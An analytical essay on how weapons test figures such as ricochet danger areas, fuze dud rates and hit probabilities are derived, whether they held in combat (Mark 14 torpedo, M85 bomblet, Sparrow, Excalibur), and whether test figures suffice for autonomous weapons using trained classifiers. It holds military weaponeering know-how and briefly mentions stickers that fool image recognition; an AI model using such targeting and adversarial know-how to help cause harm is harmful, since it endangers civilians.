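Staff on training ranges also have to allow for ricochets, because a bullet that strikes the ground at a shallow angle can bounce off in a new direction. Test crews measure this by firing at surfaces such as sand, soil or water and recording the angle and speed at which the bullets leave.

The older way to use such data is a fixed template. Range staff take the greatest distance a round can travel, add an angle on each side for aiming errors and ricochets, add a margin for fragments, and keep people out of the resulting shape. The British allowance of 40 mils on either side for a rifle is one such angle. A template is easy to draw on a map and hard to get wrong, but it takes up a lot of land. It also doesn't distinguish between a place where one round in a hundred might land and a place where one in a hundred million might.

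The NATO guidance on danger areas uses a probabilistic method in which a computer simulates very many shots. For each shot, the computer draws an aiming error and a muzzle velocity from measured distributions, along with a ricochet angle and speed if the round strikes the ground, and calculates where the round comes to rest. Analysts set the boundary so that no more than an accepted share of the simulated rounds fall outside it. The area is usually smaller than a fixed template, and staff can redraw it if they accept more or less risk.

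The drawback is that the boundary depends on the rarest shots, for which there is the least evidence. U.S. rules for air-to-ground ranges call for an area that contains 99.99% of weapons and fragments, with 95% confidence. To demonstrate this by live firing alone, crews would need about 30,000 releases with no escapes. In practice the boundary comes from a model, and a model built on ricochets from sand may be wrong for frozen ground or rock. A fixed template drawn around the greatest possible distance is less prone to this error because it does not depend on how likely each ricochet is.

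### Counting duds

Dud rates require much less modelling. A factory makes fuzes in lots, which are batches produced from the same materials in one run. Before the army accepts a lot, a proof crew fires a random sample and counts the rounds that fail to explode. Firing uses up the sampled fuzes, so the army estimates the dud rate of the fuzes in its stores from the ones it has fired.

Samples are usually small, and a pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a crew fires 50 fuzes and accepts the lot if no more than two fail.

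| True dud rate of the lot | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 92% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 11% |

A lot with a dud rate of 5% is more likely to pass than to fail. Even if all 50 fuzes in the sample explode, the true rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence). To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the crew would have to fire 299 fuzes without a dud. An army can pool results from many lots to get a more precise average, but a battery fires from the lots it has, and a bad lot may not show up in the average.

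The result also depends on what counts as a failure. A shell that bursts only partly or explodes late did not work as intended, but it may not leave a live fuze in the ground. A planner who wants to destroy the mortar cares about every malfunction, while the people who later clear the fields care about those that left explosive behind, so the same 50 firings can give two different failure counts.

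The dud rate also changes with age. Metal parts corrode, seals leak, and explosive compounds break down with heat and damp. Armies therefore keep testing samples from stored lots, and withdraw or restrict the lots that get worse. A rate measured in the year of manufacture may be wrong for an officer whose shells have spent fifteen summers in a metal container.

The ground matters most for fuzes that work on impact. These need a sharp enough blow, and proof crews generally fire them at firm, fairly level ground, where they can also find the duds. Mud, deep snow or thick vegetation slows the shell more gently, and a shell that strikes a slope at a glancing angle may not set off its fuze. Dud rates in war have sometimes been well above the test figure, and soft ground and old stock are two reasons to expect this. A careful statement of a dud rate would therefore give the lot, its age and the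 type of ground as well as the percentage.

### Who reads the figures

Few commanders do these calculations themselves. According to the U.S. Air Force guide, weaponeers and other targeting staff take the figures from the manuals and adapt them to the aircraft, fuzes and tactics available. They prepare several options for each target in case the preferred weapon runs out or the weather prevents its use.

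Staff also have to combine the figures correctly. For an air attack, they multiply the probability of damage by the probability that the aircraft reaches the target. If these are 50% and 80%, one aircraft has a 40% chance of damaging the target, and two aircraft have a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance. The guide warns against the common mistake of combining the two damage probabilities first (75%) and then multiplying by 80% once, which gives 60%. That calculation would be correct for one aircraft carrying both weapons, because either both would arrive or neither would. Staff must also leave weapon reliability out of the probability of arrival, because the manuals already include it in the probability of damage, and a planner who doesn't know this can count the same failure twice.

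Intelligence and operations staff then usually brief the commander, each on part of the recommended plan. According to the guide, the targeting specialist should explain why the targets were chosen and know what the recommended weapons will do to them. If no option meets the objective, the staff tell the commander, who can change the objective or accept less damage. The commander decides on the goal and the risk. For the risk to civilians, DOT&E describes graphics that show the person approving the strike the aim point and the radius of collateral effects around it. The specialists keep the fragment counts and the model used to calculate the radius.

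Even many weaponeers use the software without having studied its methods. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics offers a separate course, *Weaponeering*, for people who need to know how the tools calculate their results and what assumptions are built in. It lasts two to four days and does not teach students how to use the software. Units can also send hard cases back to the joint group, whose specialists prepared seven packages of analysis for operations in 2025, according to DOT&E. A commander who doubts a figure may be unable to check it personally, but can ask someone who can usually trace it to particular firings and a particular model.

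## Three answers to whether test figures are knowledge enough

For a loitering munition that finds its targets with a trained classifier, specialists can produce the test images and the share the classifier labelled correctly, but not equations like those behind a firing table. There are three main answers to whether the test figures are enough without such equations: yes, no, and only within stated limits. Several people have argued for more than one of these answers.

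### Tested performance is enough

Gunners correct their fire without knowing why the first shell fell short. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks soldiers can use opaque software in a similar way. Weapons training teaches people when a weapon will work and when it won't, and they can recognise a situation in which an accident is likely without learning to design or repair the weapon. Explanations help engineers find out what the software has learned and correct it, and they help troubleshooters investigate after it has done something unexpected. Wood argues that explanations are much less useful during a mission.

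If the weapon operates unsupervised, nobody can act on an explanation given at the time. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover the angles from which the weapon might detect a vehicle, the light, the temperature and much else. A complete explanation would be too long to use, and a shortened one might leave out the factor that turned out to matter.

Wood warns that an explanation can mislead even someone who supervises the weapon and can stop it. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a heat map marks the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky", and a nearly identical map marks the parts that counted as evidence for "transverse flute". A supervisor with seconds to decide would see a sensible-looking map whether the classification was right or wrong. More detailed explanations take longer to read and may require a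 computer scientist's training. Wood also fears that armies would provide too little training if their weapons came with explanations. They might assume that anyone who had used one such system could use the next, or treat explainability as a formality before deployment.

Wood would rather rely on familiarity, as handlers do with combat assault dogs. Nobody can read a dog's mind, and even a well-trained dog sometimes does something unwanted. Armies still send dogs into combat with handlers who know them well, and Wood thinks it reasonable to hold the handlers responsible for mistakes. An animal psychologist may know far more than the handler about what drives dogs in general and still be worse at predicting what this dog will do. Wood offers his own dog, Buddy, as evidence. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing, including sniffing because there might be food and sniffing because there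 is food and Buddy hopes to reach it first. He could tell a stranger that the second kind is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know how fast Buddy usually sniffs.

Besides a test figure, Wood wants each opaque system, or small group of linked systems, to have a dedicated handler who ideally trains alongside it. He also makes three large assumptions: that the army acts in good faith, that developers test the software hard in conditions likely to cause mistakes, and that the software stops learning before deployment.

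On those assumptions, he thinks the bigger danger lies in how people and machines work together. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood thinks better communication among the people involved could have prevented the attack, and that the opacity of Aegis did not cause the crew's mistake. He adds that opacity matters less in some kinds of fighting than in others. Software that flies a jet in a dogfight almost certainly makes some opaque decisions, but it is much less likely to attack the wrong target there.

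Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) warns about the figures themselves. He imagines rating a rifle's reliability from 0 to 1, where reliability means only how seldom it jams. Even this simple rating fails, because the rifle may jam more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, more often again in a swamp and most often in a sandy desert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it jams once in 2,000 rounds in the temperate forest and once in 200 in the desert. If testers fire half their rounds in each place, they will report one jam in about 364 rounds. That figure would mislead soldiers in both places, because the rifle jams less than a fifth as often as that in the forest and nearly twice as often in the desert.

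The user matters as well. A marine who regularly clears sand from the breech will have fewer jams in the desert than one who doesn't. An autonomous weapon depends on even more people, since a robot that does a rifleman's job needs specialists to maintain its body, software and ammunition. Wood concludes that the useful question is whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task and user. Unlike a single accuracy rate for a classifier, a firing table goes some way towards answering that question, because it has separate corrections for wind, propellant temperature and air density.

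In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Missy Cummings (2019), a robotics professor and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot, starts instead from the mistakes people make. Campaigners for a ban often insist on "meaningful human control" over these weapons, a phrase Cummings finds too vague to apply. It could mean that a person 4,000 miles away launches the weapon, or that someone watches a video feed until impact and has a few seconds to call off the strike.

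People were in control in both accidents she describes. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error.

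Cummings would replace control over each use with certification at two levels. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed service would then have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. If a weapon for moving targets ever met it, she thinks armies would be obliged to use that weapon. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents.

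Her standard requires a test figure for people as well as for the weapon. Suppose trained crews misidentify 2% of vehicles and a classifier misidentifies 1%. Testers would need to show about 2,300 vehicles to the crews and as many to the classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

In 2019 Cummings did not think learned computer vision was close to meeting her standard. The software could mislabel a school bus lying on its side, and vehicles in odd positions are common on a battlefield. Engineers also could not predict when it would make such a mistake. Her judgement was about the technology of 2019, and a later system could still meet her standard by outperforming people in tests.

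*From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the U.S. Army War College, accepts tested reliability as a standard of trust for classifiers that identify enemy vehicles, the kind of software the officer would be using. Its reason is that people can, at least in principle, check an identification and retrain the model if it was wrong. The article treats generative AI for intelligence analysis and planning as a harder case. Wood has since extended his argument to law in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which focuses on when commanders must take greater care rather than on the technology itself.

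### The precedent does not carry over

A soldier who has trained on one M777, a 155 mm howitzer, can operate any other M777 without more training. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* contrasts this with machine learning weapons, which will not be as easily interchangeable.

The contrast is sharpest for a weapon that keeps learning in use, because its test figures describe an earlier version of the software. Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo raise this objection in *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). Wood reports their argument that machine learning makes such weapons inherently unpredictable as well as opaque. An attacker who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot be confident of directing it only at military targets, as the legal rule of distinction requires. Wood replies that Blanchard and Taddeo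 rely on a strict definition of autonomous weapons, and he leaves weapons that learn in the field out of his own argument.

The ICRC's concern also covers software that has stopped learning. A commander who fires a howitzer chooses the target, the place and the moment, but one who launches an autonomous weapon chooses only a general type of target. What the weapon attacks, and where and when, then depends on what its sensors detect. The ICRC argues that commanders will struggle to meet their legal obligations if they cannot foresee the consequences of launching the weapon.

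Testing has limits, because testers cannot say what share of the weapon's possible outputs they have tried. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem, since rare but dangerous situations may take millions or billions of kilometres of driving to show up. Simulations can add scenes, but whoever builds one has to know which scenes are critical, and then someone has to test the simulation. In war, the enemy will also try to fool the software. Researchers have put small stickers on a stop sign and made the kind of image recognition used in self-driving cars read it as a speed limit sign.

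Equations extended the howitzer's test results from a handful of elevations to every range in the table. Developers have no comparable way to predict from a classifier's results on test photographs how it will perform on other scenes. In 2021 the ICRC called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether a system performs as consistently in use as it did in tests. Operational predictability concerns whether its users can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission. In a passage that Wood quotes, Holland Michel imagines a drone that maps a tunnel network. The drone may be technically predictable and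 exceptionally reliable, but the people who send it in don't know what it will find, so they can't know exactly what it will do.

For the officer near the village, a 95% detection rate is evidence of technical predictability, but it doesn't show which vehicles will drive through the area while the munition is overhead. Wood accepts the tunnel example but argues that a team of soldiers in the same tunnels would be unpredictable in the same way, and that their commander would only need to know how they would respond to what they might meet. The disagreement is therefore about whether testing can provide that knowledge for opaque software.

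Holland Michel's later work gives a reason to doubt that it can. UNIDIR's *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises a report on how data problems affect autonomous systems. Such systems may perform worse in the real world than in tests, and some of their failures are certain to happen but impossible to anticipate. Holland Michel told UNIDIR that autonomous systems fail in ways that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

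Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates why this matters to soldiers. If tests reveal that a targeting camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers will know to watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people, and this never came up in testing, the test figure would not include the error and the soldiers would have no reason to suspect it until the shooting was over.

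It is also unclear how much predictability would be enough. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's 2020 report, listed how to measure and enforce such a threshold among the open questions.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, so it is a misunderstanding to call them simply unpredictable. But nobody can verify how they behave in all conditions, so operators are unsure where the safe conditions end. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the International Date Line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The developers obviously knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

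Scharre doubts that better testing can remove all such faults. He cites estimates that software typically contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing can sometimes cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors.

Neural networks add a further difficulty, because their mistakes don't resemble human ones. Scharre describes a study in which networks were generally as good as people at recognising objects, but identified static and wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A soldier would have little basis for predicting which scenes would confuse such a network.

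A flaw in one weapon's software is likely to be present in every other weapon of the same type. People vary more, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Suppose that 100 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of misidentifying a vehicle in some new setting. On average one soldier makes the mistake, and the chance that ten or more do is negligible. Now suppose that 100 munitions run identical software, and the setting has a 1% chance of triggering a shared flaw. The average is still one mistake, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100. An error in a howitzer's mean point of impact also affects every shell in a mission, but an observer can usually see and correct it after the first round or two.

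The harm from such a flaw depends on how long the weapon operates before anyone can intervene. Scharre compares a radar-seeking missile that flies for about four and a half minutes with a loitering munition that searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flaw, the loitering munition would have far more chances to find a wrong target.

More recent work raises similar concerns. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for separate rules for weapons that use modern AI, partly because such weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor or biased data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) argues that trust in these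 systems begins with seeing how they work.

In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, asks whether good test results are enough when the software may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons. For instance, a classifier might do well because all the tanks in the test pictures stood on churned mud, and then fail to recognise a tank on a paved road. Boothby acknowledges that people make mistakes too, but he suggests that other people can identify, understand and learn from a human mistake, while doing the same with an AI system's mistake may be impossible or take too long.

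### Figures are enough inside limits

Despite his warnings, Scharre thought in 2016 that armies could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few situations. The weapons would have to attack military vehicles, in places without civilians, and under tight limits on time and area. Others have based a general answer on such limits.

Restrictions help partly by reducing variety. If a munition flies only in daylight over open farmland, testers can collect many pictures of those conditions, and the mission is more likely to resemble the test. Similarly, the ICRC says that among civilian machines, an aircraft's autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car, because airspace is generally a simpler environment than a street.

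They also reduce the number of objects that the software could get wrong. Among 10 tanks and 2,000 trucks, a classifier that finds 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of trucks for tanks was wrong in about two thirds of its reports. If the commander confines it to a stretch of front line with 10 tanks and only 50 trucks, it will on average find 9.5 tanks and mistake half a truck for a tank. Only 5% of its reports will then be wrong, although the software is the same.

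Armed forces have long used autonomous weapons in this way. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which found 49 existing weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. They generally attacked objects such as missiles, aircraft and radars. Armed forces used them mostly at sea or around military bases, where there were fewer civilians, and turned on autonomous mode only for limited periods. Nearly all had a human supervisor who could intervene.

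*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a report for SIPRI and the ICRC by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, then set out the possible limits in more detail. It describes three types of control. Controls on the weapon restrict the types of target it may attack, the area it may cover and how long it may operate. Controls on the environment include zones that keep civilians out. The third type involves people who supervise the weapon and can step in. The officer near the village might restrict the munition to tracked vehicles in a square kilometre of farmland for twenty minutes in daylight, with an operator watching the video feed.

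*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) would give commanders more freedom. Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, wrote the paper for CNAS. In his view, anyone who authorises a weapon with autonomous functions must know enough about its expected performance, the intended target, the environment and whether civilians are present. Commanders and operators also need training in what the weapon can and cannot do, but Work does not require them to know how its software reaches an answer. Once a person has decided to attack, the weapon may complete the attack without supervision, within set limits of space and time.

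Work considers constant supervision impractical. One American cluster bomb released 40 submunitions, each of which could find and attack an armoured vehicle within seconds. Giving each a human supervisor would take 40 people.

Two of his historical examples show how much the limits matter. The U.S. Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. The risk of a mistaken attack was very low because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilians underwater, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a munition that could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders worried about mistaken attacks, especially if the search covered a larger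 area or lasted longer.

Wood comes close to the same position in a note to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. He imagines an autonomous weapon that clears an enemy trench and can operate only there and only briefly. A commander who shells a trench does not have to make a new judgement for each shell, and Wood thinks the same arguably holds for the autonomous weapon.

Boothby also favours limits. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a required level for each use. On a scale of zero to ten, a decision to launch a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and any use of force would probably require a high score. Before a state adopts a weapon, its lawyers review it for the circumstances of its intended use. Boothby says the tests must replicate the kinds of data and tasks involved in that use. Commanders may then assume the weapon is lawful, but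 only within the limits the state has given them. If the intended use changes, they need new legal advice.

People who favour limits disagree about how tight they should be. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that limits might reduce unpredictability "to some extent". It doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with the law outside very narrow scenarios and very simple environments, and it regarded machine learning as an added source of unpredictability. Its 2021 position would rule out autonomous attacks on people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits such as attacking only targets that are military by nature, operating only where no civilians are present, and maintaining effective human supervision, which Work treats as optional.

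### Where the answers part

Some of the disagreement is about words. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, notes that people use "transparency" for explainability, predictability and reliability, among other things. A government that promises transparency may therefore be promising an explanation or just a test figure. There are also four substantive disagreements.

- Do test figures survive combat? Appeals to precedent assume that figures for shells and missiles were good enough in war. If they were often badly wrong and armies managed anyway, a classifier's figures might not need to be very accurate either. But if armies managed only because observers could see where the shells landed, the precedent would not cover a weapon that nobody is watching.

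- Does anyone have to know the mechanism? Wood thinks engineers should have explanations wherever possible, but he would let soldiers use a well-tested weapon without them. The ICRC wants a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently explain.

- Is misidentifying a target like missing it? Cummings would count both as errors and compare the totals with those of human crews. However, a shell that misses usually lands somewhere near a target that a person has chosen, while a misidentified bus may be a long way from any military target. Scharre's shared flaws also make it possible for many weapons to misidentify the same kind of object at once.

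- Can anyone write down the limits? An area and a time are easy to specify. The setting is harder, because nobody knows exactly which features of a scene affect the classifier's answer. If it depends on mud or the length of shadows, a commander could obey every written limit and still send the weapon into conditions that the tests never covered.

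## Did test figures for conventional weapons hold in combat?

In several well-documented cases, the figures commanders relied on proved badly wrong in combat. One American missile succeeded in 57% of trials with new missiles and in 13% of combat firings. The main causes of these gaps were trials that differed from combat, weapons used in ways their designers had not planned for, enemy countermeasures, and officials who did not believe users' reports.

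### Trials unlike combat

The Mark 14 was the U.S. Navy's newest submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War. Each torpedo came with a log of its runs on the test range at Newport, Rhode Island, and the submarine's torpedo officer used the log to choose settings. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, officers could not tell from the logs that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet too deep. A torpedo aimed at a hull could pass underneath it.

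The fault stayed hidden because the depth recorder used on test runs had the same fault as the depth-control mechanism. Both measured water pressure in places where it differed from the pressure at the torpedo's true depth, so their readings agreed but were wrong. Newport sometimes also fired torpedoes through nets, since the hole shows the real depth. But nets sag and drift in a current, so when the two methods disagreed, staff believed the recorder.

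Other shortcuts in testing hid the fault. Test torpedoes carried a practice head full of liquid, which they expelled at the end of the run so that they floated and crews could recover them. The practice head closely matched the real warhead until the Bureau raised the explosive charge from 507 pounds to 668. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging it, and nobody checked how far under it they went.

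The torpedo's secret magnetic exploder was tested even less. Its designers meant it to sense the change in the earth's magnetic field near a ship and set off the warhead beneath the hull, where there was no armour. On 8 May 1926, a torpedo with this exploder sank an old submarine on the first shot. The Navy did not test it destructively again before the war. Most other tests took place at the same magnetic latitude, although the field varies around the world. In the Pacific, some torpedoes exploded before they reached the target.

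Other torpedoes hit and did not explode. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, and a hard, direct hit could jam it. Newport had noticed the problem in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, which worked until the Navy made its torpedoes faster. Some faults also made others harder to detect. Early explosions became obvious only after crews had corrected the depth, and the full number of duds became obvious only after they had switched off the magnetic feature.

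A more recent case is the M85, an Israeli bomblet. Each 155 mm shell scatters 49 of them. The bomblet has an impact fuze and a self-destruct device that should set it off a few seconds later if the fuze fails. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compares its trial results with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired it in 2006.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British commanders assumed a dud rate of 0.74%, the same figure that acceptance firings had given. A Norwegian trial in 2006 counted 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets, or 1.11%. At three sites in Lebanon where researchers could work out how many shells had opened normally, the rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. At the Norwegian rate, gunners would have had to fire about 31 shells to leave the 17 duds found at the 11.5% site, but searchers there found evidence of only three shells that had opened normally.

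King and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only sites where someone had reported duds, so 10% may be too high for southern Lebanon as a whole. The 12.2% figure comes from a single shell that left six duds. But they left out shells that failed to open properly, and including those would have raised the rate at that site to 25%.

The Norwegian trial took place on flat, hard gravel, which suits an impact fuze. So few impact fuzes failed that the trial tested only 35 self-destruct devices, and 9 of them failed. The Norwegian guns also could not fire the strongest charge that some Israeli guns can. A stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, which damages more bomblets. Even in the trial, 1.47% of the bomblets fired with the strongest charge were duds.

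These differences don't obviously explain a tenfold gap, because the ground at the Lebanese sites was mostly hard and stony too. About half of the duds there were fully armed, meaning both the fuze and the self-destruct device had failed. This happened to roughly 5 in every 100 bomblets, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the Norwegian trial. King and colleagues suspect faulty explosive parts, such as the detonator that both devices share.

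### A different kind of fight

The Sparrow was a radar-guided missile that American fighters carried in Vietnam. After years of poor results, the U.S. Navy had Captain Frank Ault review how its air-to-air missiles were built, maintained and fired. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually known as the Ault Report, gives the Sparrow's success rate at each stage. The overall kill probability is the product of these rates.

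| Stage | Tests of new missiles | Fleet firings in the United States | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile and the aircraft's missile control system both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| No misfire | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew fires correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| **Overall** | **57%** | **23%** | **13%** |

Most of the drop appeared before combat. Fleet missiles had been stored, handled and repeatedly flown under an aircraft's wings or body, and they depended on a control system that squadrons struggled to maintain. The production tests concentrated on the missile rather than the whole system, and Ault's team concluded that these tests did not adequately simulate the "real world".

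The missile, the control system and the fuze performed nearly as well in combat as in the fleet firings. The further drop in performance came from misfires and from the crews. According to the review, most of the misfires happened because engineers had adapted a missile made for rail launch so that aircraft could eject it downwards.

It is harder to blame the crews for their results. Engineers had designed the system to shoot down large bombers that flew high and did not manoeuvre. Over Vietnam, crews fired it at small fighters that turned hard at low altitude, and many missiles missed because the target was outside the zone in which the missile could reach it. The cockpit did not show that zone well, and crews had to look down at their instruments in the middle of a fight. The system also needed about five seconds to settle and launch. The 99% figure from the production tests therefore described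 performance on an easier task than combat.

### An enemy who adapts

Excalibur is a 155 mm shell that steers to its target using GPS and motion sensors. The U.S. Army tested a new version in Arizona in early 2014. According to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, 97% of the shells worked, and half landed within 2 metres of the aim point, compared with the Army's requirement of 10 metres. The shells met the accuracy requirement both with and without GPS jamming.

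In 2024, The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of the shell's performance against Russian forces. More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the share fell below 10% over the following months. The assessments attributed the drop to Russian jamming, and Ukraine stopped using the shell that year. The exact rate is uncertain because crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and observers did not see many of them land. Jamming may not be the whole explanation, since some guided shells from other countries also became less effective even though they did not rely on GPS.

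The Post does not say which version of Excalibur Ukraine received. But even a trial that includes jamming is informative only if the enemy's jammers resemble those in the trial. The result also goes out of date as the enemy adapts. The United States supplied Ukraine with JDAMs, which are GPS-guided bombs, in February 2023. Within weeks, some were missing their targets by 65 feet to three quarters of a mile. Improved guidance arrived in May, but Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures and the hit rate reached its low point in July. Ukrainian officials told the Post they expected weapons that were still effective to become less so within a year.

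### Whom to believe

Combat can correct a figure only if someone records accurately what happened. War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* recounts that in the summer of 1941, the Royal Air Force claimed in a paper to the British Cabinet that "a large proportion" of its bombs were hitting their targets. The claim relied on crews' reports of what they thought they had bombed at night over a blacked-out country, not on tests.

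By then the Air Ministry had begun fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs dropped. Fandom's *Butt Report* describes how David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims. Of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their target, only one in three had come within 5 miles of it, and a circle of that radius covers almost 80 square miles. The proportion fell from two in three over the French ports to one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and from two in five under a full moon to one in fifteen under a new moon.

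Users' complaints about the Mark 14 torpedo were largely right, but officials doubted them. As early as 1938, destroyer crews off California had seen practice torpedoes come up in 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The Bureau of Ordnance sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling. When submariners complained during the war, they joked that the Bureau defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss".

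The submarine force eventually ran its own test in June 1942, when the USS *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set for 10 feet and it cut a net at 25 feet, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. The Bureau already had reason to suspect a problem. Newport tests in October 1941 seemed to show the torpedo running 4 feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog.

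The Bureau did have some grounds for its doubts. Submariners thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, but the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2% after analysing their combat reports. Through a periscope, an early explosion can look like a hit. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command itself reported only nine failures of the contact exploder in more than 1,800 firings. Some captains hit with over 60% of their torpedoes and others with under 10%, which suggested that people were the problem.

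Some captains also distorted the record. They switched off the magnetic exploder against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3*. In 1942, American submarines in the Pacific claimed to have sunk 211 ships with 1,442 torpedoes, but Japanese records later confirmed 109, according to Defense Media Network.

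Better cameras did not end such disputes. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon reported that F-117 stealth aircraft had hit their targets with 1,634 of 2,040 bombs, or 80%. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the U.S. government for Congress, checked this figure in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997). Some reported hits had no supporting video or conflicted with other records, so the GAO estimated the true rate at between 55% and 80%. Crews had also released their bombs only 75% of the time, as weather often prevented release. Multiplying the two rates gives 41% to 60%, the range in the GAO's summary. A planner needs this lower range because it accounts for the times when crews did not release their bombs.

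The GAO also examined a manufacturer's slogan for its laser-guided bombs, "one target, one bomb". Each of 20 sampled targets had received at least two of the most advanced bombs, and the average was four. The Pentagon replied that most of these targets were bunkers, shelters or bridges, which usually need more than one bomb even with a direct hit, and the GAO agreed. Some of the bombs were unnecessary, however. Crews hit one bunker at least seven times, although video showed that the third and fourth bombs had done the required damage.

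Guided bombs did improve on the bombing of earlier wars, even though the slogan was wrong. In response to the GAO, Air & Space Forces Magazine cited an average of 2.2 guided bombs per target destroyed, compared with 176 bombs in Vietnam and 9,000 in the Second World War. The GAO itself acknowledged that the performance of some of these weapons may have been unprecedented.

### Where the figures held

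Artillery firing tables have a better record. The British Army's 1945 inquiry into predicted fire did not find the tables to be the main source of error. Excalibur also seems to have done well before Russian forces began jamming it. DOT&E reviewed combat reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and concluded that American units had used earlier versions effectively in towns, with little collateral damage. DOT&E did not publish a hit rate, so its conclusion is weaker evidence than the Ukrainian count.

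Nearly 90% of GBU-39s, small American guided bombs dropped from aircraft, struck their targets in Ukraine, according to the assessments the Post obtained. The Post gives no test figure to compare this with, but the result shows that jamming did not defeat every guided weapon.

Firing tables may have worked in combat because they predict a shell's flight, which the enemy can't change. Air slows a shell the same way over a battlefield as over a proving ground. The Sparrow's fuze also did as well in combat as in fleet firings. A hit rate is less likely to hold in combat because it depends on the crew, the target and what the enemy does.

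These cases show that a figure can be wrong by a factor of four or even ten after professional staff have tested the weapon. They don't show how often test figures fail, because they are famous for what went wrong. Ault reviewed the Sparrow because it kept missing, and researchers studied the M85 because clearance teams kept finding duds. A fuze that works as expected rarely leads to an inquiry, and armed forces keep much of their combat data secret.

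### Could combat correct the figures?

| Weapon | Figure or claim | Basis | Combat record | Main causes of the gap | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
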